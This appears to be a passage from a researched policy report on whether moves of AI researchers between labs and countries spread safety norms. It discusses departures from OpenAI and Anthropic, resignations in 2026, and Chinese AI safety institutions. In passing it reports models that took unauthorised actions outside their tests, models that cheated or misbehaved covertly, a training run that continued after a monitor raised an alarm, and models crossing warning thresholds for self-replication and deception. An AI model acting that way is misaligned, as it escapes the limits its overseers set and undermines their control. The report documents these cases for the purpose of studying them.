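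The output of researchers with Chinese partners fell relative to the others, especially when measured by citations, which fell 10% according to ABC 17 News. Output fell most in fields that had relied heavily on NIH money and on joint work with China, which suggests that the investigations were a cause. The later years are harder to interpret because China kept its borders closed during the pandemic for longer than most countries. Neither the United States nor China seems to have gained from the other's loss. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that in the most affected fields both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did.

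Scientists told the researchers that they had become reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese partners. People who judge research proposals may add to the effect. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, showed American policymakers and scientists proposals that were identical except for where a key collaborator worked. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal with a collaborator in China than one with a collaborator in Germany. Asian scientists showed the same reluctance.

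*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that as tensions rose, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States fell by 8–11%, while the output of researchers in China did not fall in the same way. Lim (2024) reported the American decline as up to 6%, a figure from the paper's first version that has since been corrected.

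Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States also had a 10% higher rate of exit. If all these exits were departures from the country, and the same increase applied to the 2.3% of Chinese-origin AI researchers who leave American institutions each year, about two more per thousand would leave annually. The drop in new students is a much larger change.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy cannot fully explain this, and that perceived hostility had a chilling effect. They also found that scientists in China now cite American research less, while American scientists cite Chinese research about as often as before. If the same has happened in AI, Chinese researchers may be reading less American safety research, as well as less about the coding techniques that the US government wants to protect.

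### Students abroad and democracy at home

Norms are harder to measure than patents. The most ambitious attempt, *Foreign Students and Democracy* (Spilimbergo, 2006), uses United Nations records of where students from nearly every country studied abroad between 1950 and 2003. For each home country, Spilimbergo averaged the democracy scores of the countries that hosted its students, on a scale from 0 to 1. He then tested whether countries whose students had gone to more democratic hosts were more democratic five years later, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends.

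*Democracy and Foreign Education* (Spilimbergo, 2008) found that countries tended to become more democratic when their students abroad studied in more democratic countries. If a tenth of a country's students abroad switched from complete dictatorships to full democracies, the average democracy score of their host countries would rise by 0.1. Five years later, the home country would score roughly 0.02 to 0.04 higher on the index from the think tank Freedom House, depending on what else the calculation included. The number of students abroad had a less consistent effect than where they studied. People can bring home bad norms too. The published paper's appendix reports that, on one index, countries with more students in dictatorships later became less democratic.

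The main weakness is that these students were not randomly assigned to host countries. Chileans began choosing more democratic countries about five years before General Pinochet's rule ended. They may have helped bring democracy to Chile, or they may have chosen those countries because they expected Chile to become democratic. Spilimbergo checked whether a country's past level of democracy predicted its students' destinations, and on two of three indices it did not. That is only partly reassuring, because students could still have been responding to changes they expected.

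The result is also weaker for recent decades. When Spilimbergo split the data at 1985, the level of democracy in host countries had a statistically significant effect on all three indices in the earlier period but on only one in the later period. A standard test rejects the assumptions behind all six estimates, so the split does not show that the effect disappeared, but it makes the effect an unreliable guide to what Chinese researchers take home today.

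Even if the effect is real, its mechanism is not clear from the numbers. The students might spread ideas, or use their access to foreign media to make repression more damaging to the government. Spilimbergo also suggests that foreign-educated experts can be so scarce that a government has to accept their conditions, including a reasonable level of democracy, to get them to serve as ministers. A sought-after AI researcher could likewise refuse to join a lab unless it agreed to test its models. That would change the lab's practice even if the researcher changed nobody's mind.

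Studying in a democracy does not guarantee democratic values, as Spilimbergo admits. Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, studied in France from 1949 to 1952. Later work on political leaders suggests that what people study also matters. The Journal of Politics blog's *Can You Teach Democracy?* reports that leaders educated at British and American-style institutions are more likely to carry out liberal reforms than those educated in Western Europe. It attributes this to many Western European universities requiring less social science and humanities from students on technical courses.

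### Directors and collaborators who return

Mariassunta Giannetti, Guanmin Liao and Xiaoyun Yu studied returnees to China in a 2015 paper in the *Journal of Finance*. Chinese provinces introduced policies to attract talented emigrants at different times, which increased the local supply of people with foreign experience. This let the economists compare listed companies in provinces that had such a policy with those in provinces that did not yet have one.

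After companies appointed directors with foreign experience, they performed better, did more business abroad and improved their governance, for example by manipulating reported earnings less. Honest accounting resembles a safety norm in that it restrains a company and managers under pressure are tempted to drop it. But it also helps a company raise money from foreign investors, so the directors may have brought a useful business method more than a moral conviction. The commercial reward for testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is less obvious.

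Contacts seem to last as well. Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, reconstructed the careers of 97,308 people who began doing research in India. About 28% moved abroad at some point, and 73% of those had no recorded return. Those who returned kept a share of foreign co-authors 32 to 40 percentage points higher than that of colleagues who had never left. Their papers also kept a citation advantage, although their annual output settled back to about their peers' level.

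The researchers compared people with similar earlier records, but this cannot remove every difference between those who leave and those who stay. Still, the Indian careers suggest that the kind of expert network Haas described can last after its members return home. We cannot tell from co-authorship whether the returnees kept any norms they had learned.

### Cardiologists who changed region

Doctors in different parts of the United States treat similar heart attacks very differently. Some of the difference might come from the doctors' own training and preferences, and some from the hospitals and colleagues around them. David Molitor separated the two in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (2018) by following cardiologists who moved.

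One study compared cardiologists who started in the same region and practised alike, then moved to regions with different habits. In the first year after the move, their use of cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure for examining the heart's arteries, changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every point of difference between the old region and the new one. It then changed no further. For example, if a cardiologist moved from a region where 30% of patients have the procedure to one where 50% do, the doctor's own rate would rise from 30% to between 42% and 46% within a year.

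In this case the workplace matters more than the person, and its effect is quick. Doctors who move still retain 20% to 40% of the difference between regions. Nobody knows whether the same proportions apply to AI labs, but if they did, a tester who moved from a lab that spends ten weeks on each model to one that spends two would push for, or manage, between about three and a half and five weeks.

Some of the adjustment may not involve the doctor's beliefs. A cardiologist can't perform a catheterisation in a hospital without the equipment, however strongly they favour the procedure. Similarly, a safety researcher needs computing power, access to the unreleased model and time before the launch to run tests. A researcher who stops running tests at a new lab may still think the lab ought to run them.

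Returning directors apparently changed their companies, while cardiologists who moved mostly adapted, and authority is a likely reason for the difference. A cardiologist joins a hospital with its own routines, while a director helps to supervise the managers who set them. The émigré chemists had a different kind of influence, because they attracted newcomers whose habits had not yet formed. People who move probably adopt local habits when they take an ordinary post in an established organisation, and are more likely to spread their own when they can give orders, train beginners or found something new. This is an inference from quite different settings, because no single study varied the mover's authority while holding everything else fixed.

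### Stem cell scientists and ethical limits

Strict rules might also drive researchers away. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, because making new ones destroyed embryos. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money. Aaron Levine, a public policy scholar, compared stem cell scientists with other biomedical scientists, whom the limit did not affect.

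In a 2006 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, Levine found that American stem cell scientists were more likely than other American biomedical scientists to receive job offers from abroad. His later survey work found that they preferred American states with permissive policies. Both results suggest that ethical limits can influence where researchers want to work. But scientists who received offers did not necessarily move, and foreign employers may have wanted stem cell scientists because the field was fashionable.

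The comparison with AI is also loose. The funding limit kept scientists from work they wanted to do, whereas a rule requiring safety tests mostly delays the release of work researchers have already done. The delay might irritate them without making them emigrate. A ban on training models above a certain size would be a closer parallel, and would presumably carry a higher risk of losing researchers.

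### How far the evidence reaches

The studies differ in how firmly they show skill moving and how firmly they show norms moving:

| Study | Evidence that skill or skilled work moves | Evidence that norms move |
|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | Strong, though the size is uncertain | None |
| Glennon | Strong for jobs, none for the people refused | None |
| Jia and colleagues; Flynn and colleagues | Moderate: suspicion reduces output and deters students | None directly; less contact between countries |
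| Spilimbergo | Not measured | Moderate before 1985, weak since |
| Giannetti, Liao and Yu | Moderate | Moderate, but hard to separate from business skill |
| Molitor | Not measured separately | Strong that most practice follows the workplace and a minority follows the person |
| Levine | Weak: offers and preferences | Not measured |

None of these studies is about AI safety, and safety norms may spread differently from democracy or medical practice. A cardiologist can see whether patients recover, but a test for dangerous abilities is meant to prevent rare disasters, so a newcomer may never be able to show colleagues that it worked. That would make the norm of testing harder to spread. On the other hand, a lab can copy testing software much faster than a country can adopt democratic habits.

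The studies also measure different parts of the process. Molitor tracked movers' own practice but did not examine whether their new colleagues changed. Moser and colleagues measured changes around the newcomers rather than in the newcomers' own practice. A full answer for AI needs both kinds of evidence, because a researcher who keeps every good habit but influences nobody adds only one careful person to a lab.

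The H-1B lottery could provide a natural experiment for AI. The odds now depend on wages, but chance still decides between candidates at the same wage level. Economists could compare labs whose safety testers won the lottery with labs whose safety testers lost. The groups would be small, and the contrast would be weakened because losing candidates who are already in the country on practical training can often keep working and enter again the next year. Glennon has already linked visa records to the activities of individual companies, but this study would also need the labs' own testing records.

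## Moves between AI labs in the United States and Britain

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together between December 2020 and February 2021 because they disagreed with its approach to safety, according to Fletcher and Khan. If founders are better placed than ordinary recruits to set an organisation's habits, Anthropic is the best test among AI labs of whether people who value caution bring it to a new organisation.

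### What Anthropic's founders took with them

Only about three of the eight founders whom Fletcher and Khan name had jobs centred on safety or policy. Daniela Amodei ran both areas, Jack Clark led policy work, and Chris Olah studied what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Most of the others worked on developing models. Dario Amodei had run research, Tom Brown was lead author of the paper on the language model GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. OpenAI and the new company both later used those laws to guide training. The departure over safety therefore gave OpenAI a competitor whose founders knew how to build the same kind of models.

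Anthropic's founders did act more cautiously at first. By the company's account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude came out in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. The delay came at some commercial cost, and ChatGPT's launch probably influenced when the company ended it.

It is harder to show that OpenAI became less careful without them. In January 2021 it hired Jan Leike from DeepMind in London to lead its alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, two years after the founders left. If their departure silenced internal critics, as the theory of exit and voice would suggest, the effect was not obvious in how OpenAI handled GPT-4.

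### How one lab's safety policy spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, on 18 December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

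Job moves explain little of this copying. The best-known moves of those years were from OpenAI to Anthropic, while the policy spread in the opposite direction. The public record does not show anyone leaving Anthropic to write a framework for either rival. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's current framework, had been a visiting scientist at Cornell and had taught at Apple's internal university, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

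Safety norms more likely spread through former colleagues and co-authors. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the non-profit group now called METR, with helping it develop the policy. Beth Barnes, who led the group, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had both worked at OpenAI. Christiano and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote a paper in May 2023 urging developers to test models for extreme risks. These ties look much like the expert network that Haas described.

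Governments then set deadlines for publishing safety policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs, and its list of good practices included "responsible capability scaling". Christiano was advising the British government's AI taskforce at the time. OpenAI replied that it was already developing such a policy. DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish one. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived.

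Government pressure is therefore the best explanation for the latecomers. It explains OpenAI less well, because OpenAI published its framework six weeks after the British summit and five months before anyone signed the Seoul promise. Competition for a reputation as a responsible company may have mattered more in OpenAI's case, though no public document shows whether it did. None of these pressures required a state to recruit researchers. Legislators have since drawn on the frameworks, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists laws in California, New York and the European Union as examples. A company may therefore have to publish such a policy even if all the employees who favoured it leave.

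### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team of about 20 people.

Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share. If so, the team had lost its authority before its members left.

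OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research, then left for Anthropic three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that by August about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about those risks. He was not a neutral source, since he had lost confidence in the company before he left, but he had seen its approval process as an employee.

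OpenAI staff continued to do safety research after the departures. In 2025 they published research on reading models' written reasoning to catch them cheating, and worked with an outside group, Apollo Research, on reducing covert misbehaviour. Yet the Financial Times reported in April of that year that testers who once had months to examine a new model were now getting days. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The timing of the shorter tests is consistent with the departures having weakened OpenAI's safety culture. But Chinese and American rivals were also releasing models much faster by then, which could have led OpenAI to shorten its tests even if the whole team had stayed.

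At Anthropic, Leike set up a group to work on three subjects, including weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that surpasses them. The Superalignment team had published the first major paper on the method in December 2023. Leike was thus leading the same research programme at a new employer within weeks. But Anthropic already wanted this kind of work, so the move is poor evidence that a researcher can bring caution to a lab that lacks it.

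Other members and colleagues joined or started different firms. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders have almost nothing to assess. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months before joining Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from the Superalignment team over an alleged leak, started an investment fund.

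### Has safety skill collected outside OpenAI?

Fletcher and Khan write that safety-minded people consistently leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. They also write that safety research elsewhere will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

Their evidence is a network of about 60 people, mostly in leading roles, and 40 organisations, linked by jobs, research collaborations and investments. The network is adequate evidence that OpenAI has sent and received more prominent people than any other lab. To support the claim about safety skill, they would also need to count the safety researchers who left, stayed and arrived, but their discussion of the network includes no such count. A record of departures omits people who stayed, such as someone who has tested models at OpenAI since 2021.

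The category "Anthropic or new ventures" also covers most of the places a senior person could go after OpenAI. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems, went to Thinking Machines, but so did Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who had worked on the later stages of training GPT-4o. Those three returned to OpenAI in January 2026. They fit the claimed pattern only if their work counts as commercial, but Fletcher and Khan say this part of training determines how a model behaves, and they include alignment among its methods.

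The claim does fit some individual choices. Nicholas Carlini, who studies security flaws in AI models, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he writes that DeepMind's leaders had made it steadily harder to publish such research, whereas everyone he questioned at Anthropic already agreed with him that safety findings should be public. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff before joining, and he admits that he received assurances other recruits might not get.

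Despite such sorting, OpenAI can still benefit from Anthropic's safety research if Anthropic publishes it, as Carlini expected. Some people also return with more power. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later headed AI safety at the US government's testing institute, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, he also sits on the committee with final approval over safety decisions. His return would offset one departure in a headcount, but a vote on whether to release a model could matter more than the work of a dozen testers who have no vote.

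Outside ratings provide some evidence, though not conclusive, against the claim that the departures of 2024 weakened OpenAI's safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, Anthropic received a C and OpenAI a D+. A year later both received a C+. The gap narrowed, when it should have widened if the departures had done such harm. However, the reviewers changed their criteria between editions, and a company could improve its grade by publishing more, even if it tested less.

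### The moves and resignations of 2026

Google DeepMind lost two famous researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Shazeer left less than two and a half years after Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring him back with part of his start-up's team.

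Neither man became known for testing models for danger, and no public report connects their moves to any change in how the labs test. Under the race model, the moves would matter by changing who is ahead. Axios adds that a star can attract other recruits. On average, the pull of earlier hires is modest. Li and colleagues estimate that an American firm's new AI hires grow with its past AI hires raised to the power 1.046, so a firm that has hired twice as many people as another can expect about 2.06 times as many new hires. Their data cover ordinary AI jobs, and a Nobel laureate may well attract more recruits.

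Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September in protest. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the post that Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. By his account, the companies differed much more in what their staff believed than in how they acted. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race.

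Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that senior employees were the most worried. Evidently, at least senior employees at Anthropic can voice such criticism without leaving.

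David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". His example was a training run that continued for two and a half hours after a monitor raised an alarm, until somebody stopped it by hand.

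An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models outgrow its ability to manage them, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training that summer while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions outside their tests. The reply shows that OpenAI can slow down, but it does not address Robinson's complaint that the company learns where the limits are by exceeding them.

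Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. Recruiting from other AI labs would not have helped much, since they draw on the same few institutions and moves between labs can spread only habits that some lab already has. Fletcher and Khan similarly argue that a small, like-minded group supplies the whole network's assumptions about safety.

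### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks nobody is ready to build self-improving AI safely, and he rejects both the claim that America must reach it before China and each company's belief that it alone would use such a system morally.

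Bengio has an interest in the answer. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to design AI that will not scheme against its users, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His appeal is therefore partly a recruitment drive backed by state money, and an unusual one because the governments are funding a cautious approach to AI.

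In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. Carlini chose Anthropic over a university or a non-profit for that reason, since he wanted to influence models before deployment. Benton says many safety researchers also fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

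Both sides can be right about different jobs. Suppose a lab releases four models a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, which makes 0.08 expected accidents a year. A safety researcher's work cuts the chance to 1.5% per model but also removes obstacles to release. If the lab then releases five models a year, the expected number falls to 0.075, so the work has helped. If it releases six, the number rises to 0.09. If a successor would do the work equally well, it makes little difference whether the researcher leaves or stays.

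On this reasoning, the case for staying is strong for someone who can stop a release and weak for someone whose work mainly helps the company ship. Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic to join METR, hoping to show that independent checks are possible. Anthropic lost a safety researcher, but he continued to examine frontier models, and what he learned at the company may improve the tests that several labs face.

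The executives answer that safety and capability do not conflict, since more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better. They accept, Nolan notes, that the consequences can be worse when such a model misbehaves. If safety and capability do not conflict, the dilemma is smaller than Bengio thinks. But the executives' claim is hard to rely on, because the summer's incidents involved some of the most capable models either company had built.

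### A weaker promise at the most worried lab

Anthropic had brought together more people who cared about catastrophic risk than perhaps any other company. But Semafor reported that on 24 February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Kaplan, a founder who had left OpenAI, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

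Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that the company promised to delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. This is close to the race model's prediction that caution depends on the size of the lead. Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct, but the new version also provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which add ways for others to judge what the company does.

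A loss of supporters cannot easily explain the change. Hubinger's and Marks's remarks seven months later show that fear of disaster was still widespread, and founders who shared it were still in charge. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the revision, had written in favour of such commitments before he joined the company, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was not there when Anthropic first made them. Mowshowitz reports that many close observers regard the revision as a broken promise, and wonders why any other lab should commit itself if Anthropic won't.

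Defenders reply that earlier versions allowed for revision if rivals did not follow, and that one company's pause would do little good while the others carried on. A company can also be tempted to decide that its model falls just short of a fixed threshold. These arguments are reasonable, but they imply that concern inside a lab was not enough to keep the promise. If the most worried lab in the industry made its caution depend on its rivals, hiring more worried people seems unlikely to solve the problem at any lab. However, Anthropic's pauses that summer suggest that a company may still stop for a specific incident after giving up a general pledge to stop.

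### Pay, contracts and public employers

The labs' approaching share sales affect who moves and who speaks out. In September Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, at which an employee with 0.001% of the company would hold a stake worth about $20 million. Employees waiting to sell have a reason to avoid a quarrel with their company. Once they can sell, they can also afford to leave, so the listings could bring more resignations later. Top researchers also consider access to computing power, a company's prospects and its leaders' sense of responsibility, according to Axios. Politics can matter too. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for DeepMind partly because of Anthropic's statements about China.

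American and British labs face different rules on non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a rival for a set period. California does not enforce them, so an engineer can leave OpenAI and join Anthropic right away. English courts will enforce a clause if it is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had kept some London staff from joining competitors for up to a year, often while paying them.

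A clause that makes researchers wait a year before joining a rival probably limits the spread of technical skill more than the spread of safety habits. Training methods change so quickly that much of what a researcher knew will be out of date after a year, but the habit of testing a model before release will still be useful. The clause also weakens the position of researchers who criticize their lab, because a manager in London has less to fear from a threat to join a rival. A foreign researcher in California may be no freer in practice, because their visa depends on a sponsor and another order like the June 2026 directive is possible.

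Governments also hire from the labs, mostly for safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier lab. People who accept that pay cut have presumably chosen the work for its own sake. They bring the state knowledge it could hardly get otherwise, but their departure leaves fewer careful people at the companies the institute has to test.

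### Why public resignations look so common

The Atlantic, Business Insider, TechCrunch, Reuters and the Chinese press all covered Robinson's departure within about two days. News outlets don't report on a tester who leaves for an ordinary reason, such as a shorter commute. A count based on news reports will therefore show that a large share of departing safety staff resigned in protest, even if the true share is small. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. A dozen public resignations would equal less than 1% of that number.

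Some departures are also hard to classify. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, not for her objections; she called the accusation "absolutely false" (CNN, 2026). In the days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI also parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. A researcher coding these cases would have to decide whether each was a punishment for dissent, usually with only the two sides' statements as evidence.

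Contracts have also kept some discontent private. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and OpenAI later said it would not take them. Others presumably signed and said nothing. Counting public resignations may therefore overstate how many safety researchers leave in protest, while missing some who would have protested if they could have afforded to.

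## Returnees and the growth of AI safety work in China

An employee who leaves an American lab over safety can join a competitor or a non-profit that tests models. China has almost no such non-profits, so its safety researchers mostly work at universities, state-backed institutes or the companies that build the models. Many of the people who lead this work studied abroad. They may have become concerned about AI while abroad, or later through papers and conferences that were equally open to colleagues who had stayed in China.

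### A field based in universities

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, tracks Chinese research on the safety of frontier models. In 2024 it found nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key research groups. In its July 2026 report, it counted 57 papers for that April and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

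Monthly output of Chinese AI safety papers almost quadrupled in about two years, whereas the NeurIPS conference took six years to grow as much. But the count gives a weak paper the same weight as a strong one, and it does not show whether any lab used the results. By 2024 Chinese testers had begun to check models for power-seeking and help with chemical or biological weapons, as well as for toxic or politically unwelcome answers.

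Funding for safety research is scarce outside the established institutions. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Foreign charities cannot easily help, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. A researcher who resigned from Alibaba over safety would probably need a university post to continue working on it.

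The field's most detailed set of rules is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the "red line", its developer should suspend development or release. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models that month, none crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical dangers.

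Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, wants capability and safety to rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph. The two have no common unit, so the line is more a slogan than a measurement. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, judges in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese models are visibly below the line, and he found that Chinese researchers did not much dispute this.

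The framework resembles an American lab's frontier safety policy, except that a research institute wrote it and no company has to follow it. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from an American think tank that focuses on technology competition, concludes that China's frontier-risk community has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

### How CnAISDA came about

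The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American government institutes that work on AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2021 a government advisory committee under Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control.

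Chinese experts who worried about AI risk gained standing at home when foreigners began including them in international discussions. Several signed a May 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Britain invited China to its November summit at Bletchley Park despite objections, and China signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the summit, which gave the Chinese experts a model to copy.

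At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several Chinese panellists responded favourably. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which dangers it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute, and websites appeared that purported to represent one. CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025 as a coalition of existing universities, research centres and ministry think tanks, so the government did not have to choose between the rivals.

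Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff or budget, or that it tested models. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. These details fit their conclusion that it exists mainly to represent China abroad. It has done a little at home since then. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

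None of this required anyone to move to another country. Singer and colleagues present the association as a case of foreign ideas spreading to a different political system without a treaty and taking a local form there. But its founders needed invitations, good English and friends at foreign universities, and studying abroad is one way to get them.

### Where the leading figures trained

The table below covers nine people. Seven are included because Singer and colleagues profile them as builders of CnAISDA, because they represent a Chinese institution on the steering committee of an international report on AI safety, as listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), or both. Those conditions favour senior figures over people who run experiments, so the table also includes Yang Yaodong, whose group produced a widely read survey of AI alignment, and Yang Min, whose group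 ran a much-discussed experiment on self-replication.

| Person | Position in China | Where they trained and worked |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist, Tsinghua | National Taiwan University, Harvard and Illinois; professor at American universities until 2004 |
| Xue Lan | Policy scholar, Tsinghua | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon; taught at George Washington University until 1996 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | AI researcher, Tsinghua | Doctorate at George Washington University; American laboratories, Microsoft, then Baidu |
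| Zhou Bowen | Director, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Doctorate at the University of Colorado; IBM until 2017, then JD.com |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister, Tsinghua | Beijing Foreign Studies University and the University of Kent; ambassador in three countries |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Doctorate at Beijing University of Technology |
| Brian Tse | Head of Concordia AI | Affiliate of GovAI, then at Oxford |
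| Yang Yaodong | AI researcher, Peking University | Doctorate at University College London; taught at King's College London |
| Yang Min | Computer scientist, Fudan University | Doctorate at Fudan |

At least six of the nine took a degree abroad, but the dates count against the idea that returnees brought AI safety to China. Xue went back in 1996, Zhang was working in Beijing by 1999 and Yao moved to Tsinghua in 2004. This was long before any lab tested a model for dangerous abilities, so these three can't have learned that norm from a foreign employer. Of the six, only Yang Yaodong was still working abroad in 2020, and none of the nine is known for safety work at a foreign frontier lab.

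The table cannot show that foreign study made anyone more careful, because it has no comparison group. Foreign degrees are common among prominent Chinese scientists regardless of their views on AI risk, and the steering committee of an international report tends to include people with foreign contacts. Foreign study was also not necessary for taking the risk seriously. Zeng did not study abroad, but he signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has briefed the UN Security Council on the same danger.

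At least one person who is not a returnee is moving to China to do AI safety work. Labenz reports that a European professor on the founding board of a new AI safety hub at Tsinghua is moving to Beijing.

### Routes that need no migrants

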